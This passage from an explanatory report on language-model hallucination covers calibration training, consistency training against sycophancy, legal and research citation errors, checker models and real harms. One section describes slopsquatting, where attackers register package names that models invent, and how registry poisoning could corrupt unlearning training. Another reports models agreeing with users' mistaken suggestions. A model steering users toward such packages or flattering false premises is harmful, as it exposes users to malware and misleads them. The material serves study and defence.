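| Accuracy, other questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other questions | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The confidence term hardly affected accuracy. With the ordinary reward, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed to be certain every time. On the other questions, training with the ordinary reward raised the calibration error above 0.40, its value before training.

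Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward. With the ordinary reward, this instruction reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped this reasoning.

Damani and colleagues think the error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. Their model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

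One variant had a more serious side effect, which was lower accuracy on subjects other than maths. Before training this variant on maths with the new reward, the team gave it 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. It had the best calibration on the other subjects, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained with the ordinary reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that the examples made the model lose some of its earlier abilities.

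### Consistency training

Unlike these rewards, consistency training doesn't require questions with known answers, because it uses the model's own answers as the target. A developer asks the model a question and records the answer. The developer then adds an irrelevant cue to the question, such as "I think it's Sydney, but I'm not sure", and trains the model to give the recorded answer to the new prompt too.

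In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore one kind of cue, then tested it on tasks that were not part of the training. The cue's influence on the model's answers fell by 86%, and the influence of other kinds of cue fell by 37% on average.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made them less likely to agree with users' mistaken suggestions. The researchers point out that the current model writes the recorded answers, so the training data don't become outdated as an older model's answers would.

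Consistency training can't correct an answer that was wrong to begin with. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right when asked normally and 60 right when the user suggests a wrong answer. Perfect consistency would raise the second figure to 80, but the model would get the other 20 questions wrong in both cases. It might also start giving the same wrong answer each time where its wrong answers used to vary, and detectors that compare several answers tend to miss repeated errors.

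Developers also have to be sure that the cue is irrelevant. A user who quotes a recent change in the law provides evidence, unlike one who only says "I think it's Sydney". The safeguard that Dutta and colleagues tested stopped models from accepting valid corrections as well as false ones. Training therefore needs examples in which the user is right and others in which the user is wrong.

### A case from description to repair

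Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made code that they download by name from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When asked for code, language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. This failure is unusually easy to study because a program can check each name against the registry.

#### How attackers use invented names

An invented package name does little harm while nobody has registered it, because the installation fails. But anyone with an email address can register the name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they invent and upload malicious packages under those names. The next person who installs one on a model's advice runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*.

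Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. These shared names make up less than 5% of the invented names but account for about 42% of the times a model named a nonexistent package.

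This concentration lets attackers reach users of several companies' models with one package. It could also help defenders, because blocking a fairly short list of names would prevent a large share of the errors. Asking a second model whether a package exists is less reliable than it seems, since both models may have learned the same wrong name.

Within about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or about 1%. At least one of these packages contained malware, and others may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

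Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of this time. He found no sign that publication led to more registrations, but his main comparison was too small to detect any increase smaller than a rise from 1% to about 10%.

#### How adaptive unlearning works

In May 2026, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, described a way to remove this failure from a finished model. They call it *adaptive unlearning*. The model first writes code for a set of prompts and lists the packages needed. A program checks each name against a copy of PyPI's index and divides the tokens of the model's response into real package names, invented ones and everything else. Training then minimises the following loss:

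**loss = 1.00 × loss on real names + 1.25 × suppression loss on invented names + 1.00 × loss on all other tokens**

The first term makes real package names more likely, and the second makes invented ones less likely. The third keeps the rest of the model's writing close to what it was. In an earlier version without the third term, the model became far worse at coding.

After several rounds of training, the model writes new answers and the program checks them again. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five of these cycles, the model rewords the prompt. Rewording makes it harder for the model to learn to avoid mistakes only on particular sentences. In one experiment, invented names fell to 3.9% of the total with six rewordings per prompt, while training on the original prompts alone left more than 10%.

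One prompt asked for a Python web framework that supported two technical standards. The model originally recommended two nonexistent packages named after the standards. During training, the probabilities of those package names fell almost to zero, and the model became nearly certain to recommend two real packages instead.

Spracklen and colleagues tested the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models, with 7 and 16 billion weights. They compared it with several alternatives, including gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the invented names less likely. The coding score below is the average share of problems solved on four programming benchmarks.

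| Model | Training | Invented package names | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| 7B | Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| 7B | Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| 16B | None | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| 16B | Gradient ascent | 13.8% | 77.4% |
| 16B | Adaptive unlearning | 6.1% | 73.2% |

In the smaller model, adaptive unlearning removed 88% of the invented names without lowering the average coding score. In the larger model it removed 78%, but the coding score fell by 4.2 percentage points. Spracklen and colleagues suggest this is because the larger model uses only some of its weights for each token, which may make the training less precise, but they didn't test this explanation. Gradient ascent halved the larger model's rate of invented names with almost no loss of coding ability, so a developer might reasonably prefer it and catch the remaining invented names with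 a registry check.

The results don't show how well the method works on new programming tasks. The team trained on only 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on 40 rewordings of the same prompts. The training may therefore have taught the models which packages to use for those 20 tasks, and only partly reduced their general tendency to invent names.

Attackers could also interfere with the training by registering an invented name before the developer copies the registry's index. The program would then classify the name as real, and the training would make the model more likely to produce it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the copy for malicious packages first. The method requires an automatic way to recognise errors, so it could be extended to academic references but not easily to general advice.

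### Are invented packages becoming less common?

Spracklen and colleagues argue that developers can't wait for better models to solve the problem. They cite Churilov's study as evidence that rates in the latest models have not improved since their original study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024. However, Queen and Zou classify the same failure as weakened in their shelf-life study.

The two conclusions can both be true if they use different baselines. In the original study, open models invented 21.7% of the packages they named, commercial models 5.2%, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, 3.6%. Churilov's five models average about 4.5%. Expressed as a ratio, as Queen and Zou report effects, that is 0.21 times the old open-model average, 0.86 times the commercial average and 1.24 times the best model's rate. The average model has improved mainly because open models have caught up.

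Spracklen and colleagues cited an early version of Churilov's figures, which put the rates between 4.6% and 6.1%. In November 2026, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and lowered every rate by about a fifth. Many of the supposed errors were correct import statements for packages whose name in code differs from their name in the registry. If the original study counted some of these as errors too, comparing its rates with the corrected ones makes newer models look better than they are.

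A programmer who replaced a typical open model from 2024 with DeepSeek V3.2 would get far fewer invented packages. Someone who had used GPT-4 Turbo would probably notice no improvement from switching to any of Churilov's five models. Churilov tested these models without search or other tools, and did not include the small open models that many people run on their own computers.

### Developers' own figures

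AI companies now advertise reductions in hallucination when they release models. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, and about 80% less likely than o3's when GPT-5 used extended reasoning. The prompts were meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT use, and the models could search the web. The two figures have different baselines, so the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning.

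OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces hallucinated claims by 52.5%. This figure is not directly comparable with the GPT-5 figures, which count answers with at least one error. In the earlier example, where each answer contains 20 independent claims and 5% of claims are false, cutting false claims by 52.5% would lower the share of answers with at least one error from 64% to 38%, a reduction of only about 40%.

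A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many errors remain. Halving a 2% error rate leaves one error in 100 claims, while halving a 40% rate leaves 20. It doesn't show whether the model gives less correct information than before either, since a model can make fewer false claims by writing shorter answers or declining more questions.

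## Adding sources, tools and checks around the model

Training can't give a model facts that appear after the training ends. Developers can build a system around the model that looks up information before the model answers and checks the answer afterwards. On the HalluHard benchmark, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, but only to 30%. The search and the checks can also introduce errors.

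### How retrieval works, and where errors enter

A system that answers from documents can make an error at each of four steps: turning the user's question into a search query, fetching documents, having the model write an answer from them, and attaching citations.

The query may leave out important information. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (retrieval-augmented generation), by Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), tested commercial tools that compare laws across all the US states. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut much of the background explaining what each question meant. The user's question may also contain a mistake. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) give the example of a question about how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to submit their safeguards to a public registry.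 The law has no such requirement, but many systems base their answers on this kind of false premise.

A search may fetch the wrong document because most search programs look for text that resembles the query. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool presented a real case as one of his, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther. A search can also miss the right document. Afane and colleagues used keyword filters to save computing time in a research tool called STARA, but the filters sometimes excluded laws with unusual wording.

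The model may then misread what the search found. For example, STARA found a Michigan law that allows the state to share information with the US Department of Agriculture for the food stamp programme. It misread the law as allowing the state to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits.

Finally, the system may cite a real source for a claim the source does not make. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer "misgrounded". Their example correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

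### Legal research tools since 2024

Companies were already advertising legal research tools with "hallucination-free" citations when Magesh and colleagues at Stanford published a study of such tools in 2024. The researchers put together more than 200 questions, registered them in advance and checked the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

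Two years later, Afane and colleagues, also at Stanford, tested newer tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state has a particular rule. They took the correct answers from a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor.

| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
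| Best ordinary retrieval system in an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw AI found most of the rules, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI missed about seven in ten rules. A lawyer who checked every law Lexis+ AI cited would still not learn about the rules it missed.

The Department of Labor attorneys also missed some rules in their survey, including 135 of STARA's 181 apparent false positives. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. But the researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, made the full correction only for that tool, so the uncorrected figures in the table give a fairer comparison. In a partial check on three topics, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives were right, so a full correction would probably not help it much.

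The 2024 and 2026 studies used different questions and tested different features, so they don't show whether the commercial tools have improved. The newer study does show that the answers depend on how the user runs the search. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions in a survey of all the states, then repeated them for three states at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

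Das and colleagues tested eight systems, which combined four models with two search methods, on 317 questions about the GDPR and a civil code in French. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. These answers usually contained only one such claim, although GPT-5 occasionally produced eight or more.

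The better search method depended on the model. On the GDPR questions, replacing keyword search with search by meaning lowered the share of affected answers from 30.9% to 20.1% for GPT-4, but raised it from 20.1% to 36.2% for GPT-5. The civil code questions showed the same pattern. Developers therefore need to test the search method and the model together, and again when they replace either.

Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. The stricter rate should never exceed the overall rate, but it does for several systems, so it is hard to interpret. They tested no models newer than GPT-5.

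### Citations in long research reports

"Deep research" systems search the web many times and write a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked such reports from 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

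As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up their sources when they have to combine too many.

Part of the decline may come from the scoring. If several sentences without citations come before a cited one, the software applies the citation to all of them. A longer report may contain more such sentences, and the software would count some as unsupported even though the model never attributed them to that source. A language model also made the judgements, and the team reviewed only 50 to 100 of them by hand. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark found much higher citation accuracy, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to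 94% for Claude with search.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through three open-source research systems in which separate components search, take notes and write the report, each working from the previous one's output. The researchers compared each component's output with its input, and counted both unsupported sentences and missing or incomplete citations as errors.

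In two systems, components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of sentences. In the third system, Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarised all the documents found for a query together made mistakes in 62% of sentences. Combining documents may not explain the whole difference, because the systems use different models and citations are easier to get right when there is only one source.

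In AI-Q, the component that writes the final reports introduced 84.7% of their errors. About 31% of these errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues told the component not to use information without a citation, and gave it passages from the sources instead of another component's notes. These changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about 5 percentage points. The diagnosis is approximate, because the automatic method used to make it agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

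### Checking the finished answer

A system can also check an answer after the model writes it. One common method splits the answer into separate claims. For example, "The court ruled for the tenant in 2019" becomes one claim about who won and another about the year.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2026) describes a system for engineers in which the model drafts an answer from retrieved documents, then turns each claim into a question and answers it from the same documents. If the model's confidence is low, the system fetches more documents and tries again. It marks any claims it still can't verify.

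The system scored 71.4 out of 100 for factual accuracy. Retrieval without the check scored 60.8, and a version in which the model checked its claims from memory scored 55.9. Joseph warns that a model without outside information may confirm its own errors. The study is weak evidence for current systems because it used models from 2023, but combining retrieval with a check makes sense. However, checking claims can't reveal what an answer left out, so it wouldn't have found the rules that Lexis+ AI missed.

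#### A second model as checker

Many systems have another model check the answer. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how far the errors of ten model judges overlap. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of answers, both will be wrong on 1% if their errors are independent, but on 2.9% if the correlation is 0.21.

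Adding more judges therefore helps less than it seems. If every pair of n judges has an error correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives:

**equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the figure Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to only about 4.6.

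Choosing the most accurate models may increase the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between more accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. A different kind of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automatic grader, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident errors. Some of these may not be real errors, since the human raters sometimes disagreed or followed conventions that the instructions didn't mention.

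A second model can still catch many mistakes because it often makes different ones, as Tan and colleagues found. But agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a reliable record.

#### Running code and checking proofs

Some checks don't depend on a model's judgement. If a model writes a program, the system can run it on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Passing shows only that the program works on those inputs. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass tests for 2023 and 2024 but get 1900 wrong. If the same model writes the program and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both.

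Mathematicians can use a proof assistant such as Lean, in which a theorem and its proof are both written in a formal language. A program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing it sounds. A proof that passes is valid unless the checker has a fault.

A proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof assistant will accept a proof that it does. So a person still has to read the statement, though usually not the much longer proof.

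| Check | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a link | The page exists | The page may not support the claim |
| Looking up a software package | The name is registered | The package may be malicious |
| Asking a second model | The second model agrees | Both models may share the error |
| Running tests | The program works on the tested inputs | It may fail on others |
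| Checking a formal proof | The proof is valid | The statement may not be the intended one |

### Errors over a hundred steps

Checks matter more when an agent has to get many steps right in a row. If errors are independent and any uncorrected error ruins the task, then:

**chance of success = (1 − share of steps wrong × share of errors not caught)ⁿ**

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task. A check that catches and corrects 90% of errors reduces the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, which raises the chance of success to about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰).

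This assumes that the check never replaces a correct step with a wrong one. If it did so for one correct step in 200, the chance of success would be only about 55%.

The calculation also assumes that the check is equally likely to catch any error. Suppose instead that half of the agent's errors come from misconceptions that the checking model shares. The checker then catches none of those and 90% of the rest. A second checker with the same misconceptions adds very little:

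| Checks | Success if checkers share no errors with the agent | Success if checkers share half of its errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% |
| One | 90% | 58% |
| Two | 99% | 60% |

A developer who tests the checker on random planted mistakes may measure the 90% and expect the results in the middle column. The developer can avoid this by testing the checker on errors the agent has actually made.

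Errors can also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent gets 10% of steps wrong in one task out of ten, and never errs in the others. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but without any check it now completes about 90% of tasks. The same check that catches 90% of errors raises this only to about 94%, because the difficult tasks contain so many errors that some get through. Recognising those tasks in advance and giving them to a person would be more useful.

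Real agents may behave more like this than like the simple formula. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It concludes that long tasks tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

One possible reason is that an early mistake leads to later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed tasks by hand for signs of this, such as a plan that had become illogical because of earlier errors. It found such signs in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough because whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgement. Where errors spread this way, checking after each step can prevent more of them than checking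 once at the end.

### A bank's plan for matching measures to causes

With so many possible measures, an organisation has to decide which to use for which error. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, propose a method for this. Both work at CIBC, a large Canadian bank. Their example is a system that extracts names, dates and amounts from documents such as loan applications and contracts. It sorts likely causes into three groups:

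| Likely cause | Example | How the system detects it | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A wrong borrower name or an invented amount | Low confidence, or different answers on repeated runs | Adjusts the confidence scores or keeps the answer that most runs agree on |
| The context | A plausible but irrelevant value after a vague instruction | Comparison of the value with a description of the field | Rewrites the instruction or summarises the document |
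| The data | A client number that doesn't exist | Comparison with databases and other sources | Retrieves current information or trains the model further on verified examples |

After each correction, the system runs the same checks again. If the error is still there, the case goes to the next group of checks or to a person.

It makes sense to look for the cause of a hallucination before choosing a fix. Further training is a slow way to supply an interest rate that changes every few weeks, and a database won't prevent errors that come from misreading instructions. But the cause isn't always clear from the error. An invented client number could come from a vague instruction as easily as from missing data, and Pesaranghader and Li accept that their categories only suggest probable causes.

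Repeating the same checks is a weakness of the design. If the model misreads a table the same way on every run, its answers will agree before and after the correction, and the model checks will pass both times. Comparing the value with the original document would be a better test because it doesn't depend on the model's consistency.

Pesaranghader and Li say their system reduces hallucinations and improves accuracy, among other benefits, but they give no measurements and don't say that CIBC uses it. The bank could test the idea by running the same documents through the full system and through a simpler one that only checks each extracted value against its source, then comparing the remaining errors and the cost of each system.

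## How wrong answers turn into harm

Wrong answers can pass every automatic check. The harm they do depends on how many answers people use, how many of the wrong ones people miss, and how serious the consequences of each missed error are. Benchmarks measure none of these. The best evidence comes from courts and scientific journals, which keep public records of what people submit, and from a few experiments with users.

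### Invented citations in court

The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on such material, and a few in which the use of AI remains unconfirmed. The database listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and more than 2,000 by late October, according to *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026).

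Most of the decisions are recent. In December 2025, eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases* (2025) counted 15 from 2023 and 53 from 2024. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 526 from American courts alone in 2025 and another 574 in the first half of 2026.

The rise may have ended, since the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026 (Keckley, 2026, *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*). Some of this fall could be due to a delay in reporting, because Charlotin relies partly on readers to send him decisions. There is no sign of a fall in Canada, where a separate database has 8 decisions from 2024, 104 from 2025 and 146 from January to late September 2026 (Droit-inc, 2026, *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA*).

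These counts can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. The counts also leave out fakes that nobody noticed, since a decision enters the database only if the judge or the other side notices a false citation in a filing and the judge writes about it. The count can rise because more people use chatbots, judges have learned to look for fakes, or models make more mistakes.

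A lawyer in Louisiana used Claude to write a motion in a personal injury case, and a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven more quotations that did not appear in the rulings cited or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He also granted part of the motion.

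In 60% of the American cases and 83% of the Canadian ones, the errors came from people representing themselves. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, said in August that filings by such litigants had become better written but contained more fictitious references, which courts now have to check one by one.

Legal Reader describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. Checking that a cited case exists would catch only the invented citations, about half of the total. Someone has to read the ruling to find the other two kinds.

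### Fabricated references in published papers

Scientific papers allow a more systematic count because a program can look up every reference. Maxim Topaz and his colleagues at Columbia University and elsewhere checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 cited a work that doesn't exist. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

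*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports far higher numbers than Topaz's team did. The audit covered 111 million references in about as many papers, drawn from three preprint collections and an archive of biomedical articles. Its conservative estimate was 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, while Topaz's team found just over 4,000 between 2023 and early 2026.

The fields covered explain part of this difference. ERR Novaator's *Analüüs* reports that invented references were especially common in computer science and the social sciences. A biomedical audit mostly leaves those fields out. The definitions may also differ. Topaz's team counted a reference as fabricated only if its title matched no existing publication, according to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. The true number is therefore very uncertain, but both audits found a steep rise in fabricated references after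 language models came into wide use.

#### Why fakes increase while models improve

Recent models rarely invent references when they write a literature review, yet more fakes reach print. Three factors determine how many do:

**fake references in print = references taken from models × share that are fake × share not caught**

Topaz's team found that fabricated references became 12 times as common in two years. If, for illustration, the models authors use now invent references a fifth as often as before, the other two factors together would have to be 60 times as large (12 × 5). That seems high even for a period of rapid growth in use, so the models authors use have probably improved less than the newest ones have in tests.

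Topaz points to wider use of language models, including older ones. A paper published in 2026 may also contain references its authors got from a model a year or more earlier. Some authors probably ask a model for a source to support a sentence they have already written, and models still often invent references in response.

Use of language models has grown, and much of it is undisclosed. An American medical journal found some AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, but only 9% of the researchers disclosed any when asked, according to Fortune (2026).

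It is harder to show that authors check references less than they used to, because a fake reference in print proves only that nobody looked it up this time. But the distribution of the fakes suggests that careless use is common. The larger audit found one or two in each of a great many papers, though its researchers had expected most to be in a small number of papers written entirely by AI.

Moderators and journals catch few invented references. According to ERR Novaator, 78.8% of them get past the moderators of arXiv, the largest preprint server. In papers first posted on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published journal version. Looking up a reference takes little skill, so most of these errors probably survive because nobody checks.

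### Whether people notice errors

Many wrong answers contain nothing as easy to check as a reference. *HalluHard*'s judge had to read whole documents to find unsupported claims, and few users will do that. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a conceptual paper, suggests that the authoritative tone of a hallucinated answer may encourage people to trust it or read it less carefully.

A model can reduce this harm by expressing uncertainty. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from an AI search engine. When an answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. This seemed to be because they accepted fewer of the wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have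 been due to chance. Expressions of doubt help only if the model uses them mainly when it is wrong, and some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, rarely use them.

People may also check a system's output less as the system gets better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in 2022 by giving 181 recruiters AI recommendations of different quality on job applications. Recruiters with the better recommendations spent less time on the applications, and judged them less accurately, than recruiters with the worse ones. This is consistent with people no longer looking for errors they rarely find. The recommendations did not come from a chatbot, so the effect may differ for language models.

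Seeing a mistake can have the opposite effect. Psychologists have found that people who watch an algorithm err often avoid it afterwards, even when they would do better to keep using it. One dramatic hallucination might therefore put a user off a system that is more accurate than the alternatives. In the formula, this lowers the number of answers used, but it also reduces the benefit from correct answers.

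### The Oxford study of health advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the University of Oxford on what people do with a model's answers. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache during an evening out. They then named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

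The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing what to do than people without a model, and they were worse at identifying conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a model.

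#### Where the right answers were lost

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model receives the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because people left out important details. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

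The second drop occurred when participants left a relevant condition that the model had suggested out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

These averages give a rough estimate of how well people filtered the model's suggestions. If everything they listed came from the model, they kept about 69% of its correct suggestions and 56% of its wrong ones. Some participants must have added their own ideas, so the real figures will differ somewhat.

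One participant held back information and used it to test the model's suggestions. Another explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

#### How far the results apply today

Bean and colleagues ran the experiment between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Newer models may well ask better follow-up questions, which would reduce the first drop. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a scenario. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might panic. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to current chatbots.

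However, the trial gives strong reason to doubt that better test scores will help users by the same amount. In some scenarios, models scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the scenario's conditions, but their users were right less than 20% of the time. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients found a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

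Much of the loss also had nothing to do with hallucination. If a patient forgets to mention a symptom or ignores a correct suggestion, the model's output may contain nothing false, so lowering the hallucination rate would not fix either problem.

### What an uncaught error costs

An error usually does more harm the later someone finds it. If a law clerk finds an invented case in a draft, the lawyer loses a few minutes. If the case reaches a filed motion, it wastes the time of the court and the other side. The worst outcome is a ruling that relies on it. A judge is usually the last person to check a citation before it affects the outcome, but judges use language models too. Charlotin lists an Indian decision from January 2026 involving a judge who relied on invented precedents.

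Recorded penalties for hallucinated case law are mostly modest. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports that about 19% of incidents had led to fines by January 2026, and that most of the American fines were below $5,000. In Canada, 77% of cases ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. Exceptions include sanctions of more than $100,000 against one lawyer in Oregon, reported in heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*.

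The consequences of an error seem to depend partly on how lawyers respond once someone points it out. The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026) summarises Adam Feldman's review of 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Nearly all of the most serious errors led to serious consequences, but such consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the mistake than when they misled the court or blamed others. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers defended six nonexistent decisions by submitting copies that ChatGPT had also made up. Lawyers who admit mistakes quickly may also tend to have made smaller ones, so candour may not explain the whole difference.

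Fines are a poor measure of harm because they punish the person who filed the document and don't show how the error affected anyone else. An opponent may have paid a lawyer to search for cases that don't exist. But The Straits Times quotes Charlotin as saying that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits.

The harm from a fake scientific reference is even harder to measure. The sentence that cites it may be true, and then a reader who looks for the source mainly loses time. Topaz told CBS News that fake references will end up in the clinical guidelines that doctors follow. That is plausible, especially for review articles, but counting fake references doesn't show how often they change a guideline or a patient's treatment. Yin notes that fake references could also distort measures of scientific influence, because they disproportionately credit men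 and researchers who are already prominent.

### When a more accurate model causes more harm

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose people use 1,000,000 answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and catch half of the errors. Developers then release a model that is wrong only 2% of the time, and people use it five times as much and check it less.

| | Older model | Newer model |
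|---|---|---|
| Answers used | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Share wrong | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of wrong answers not caught | 50% | 90% |
| Uncaught errors | 50,000 | 90,000 |

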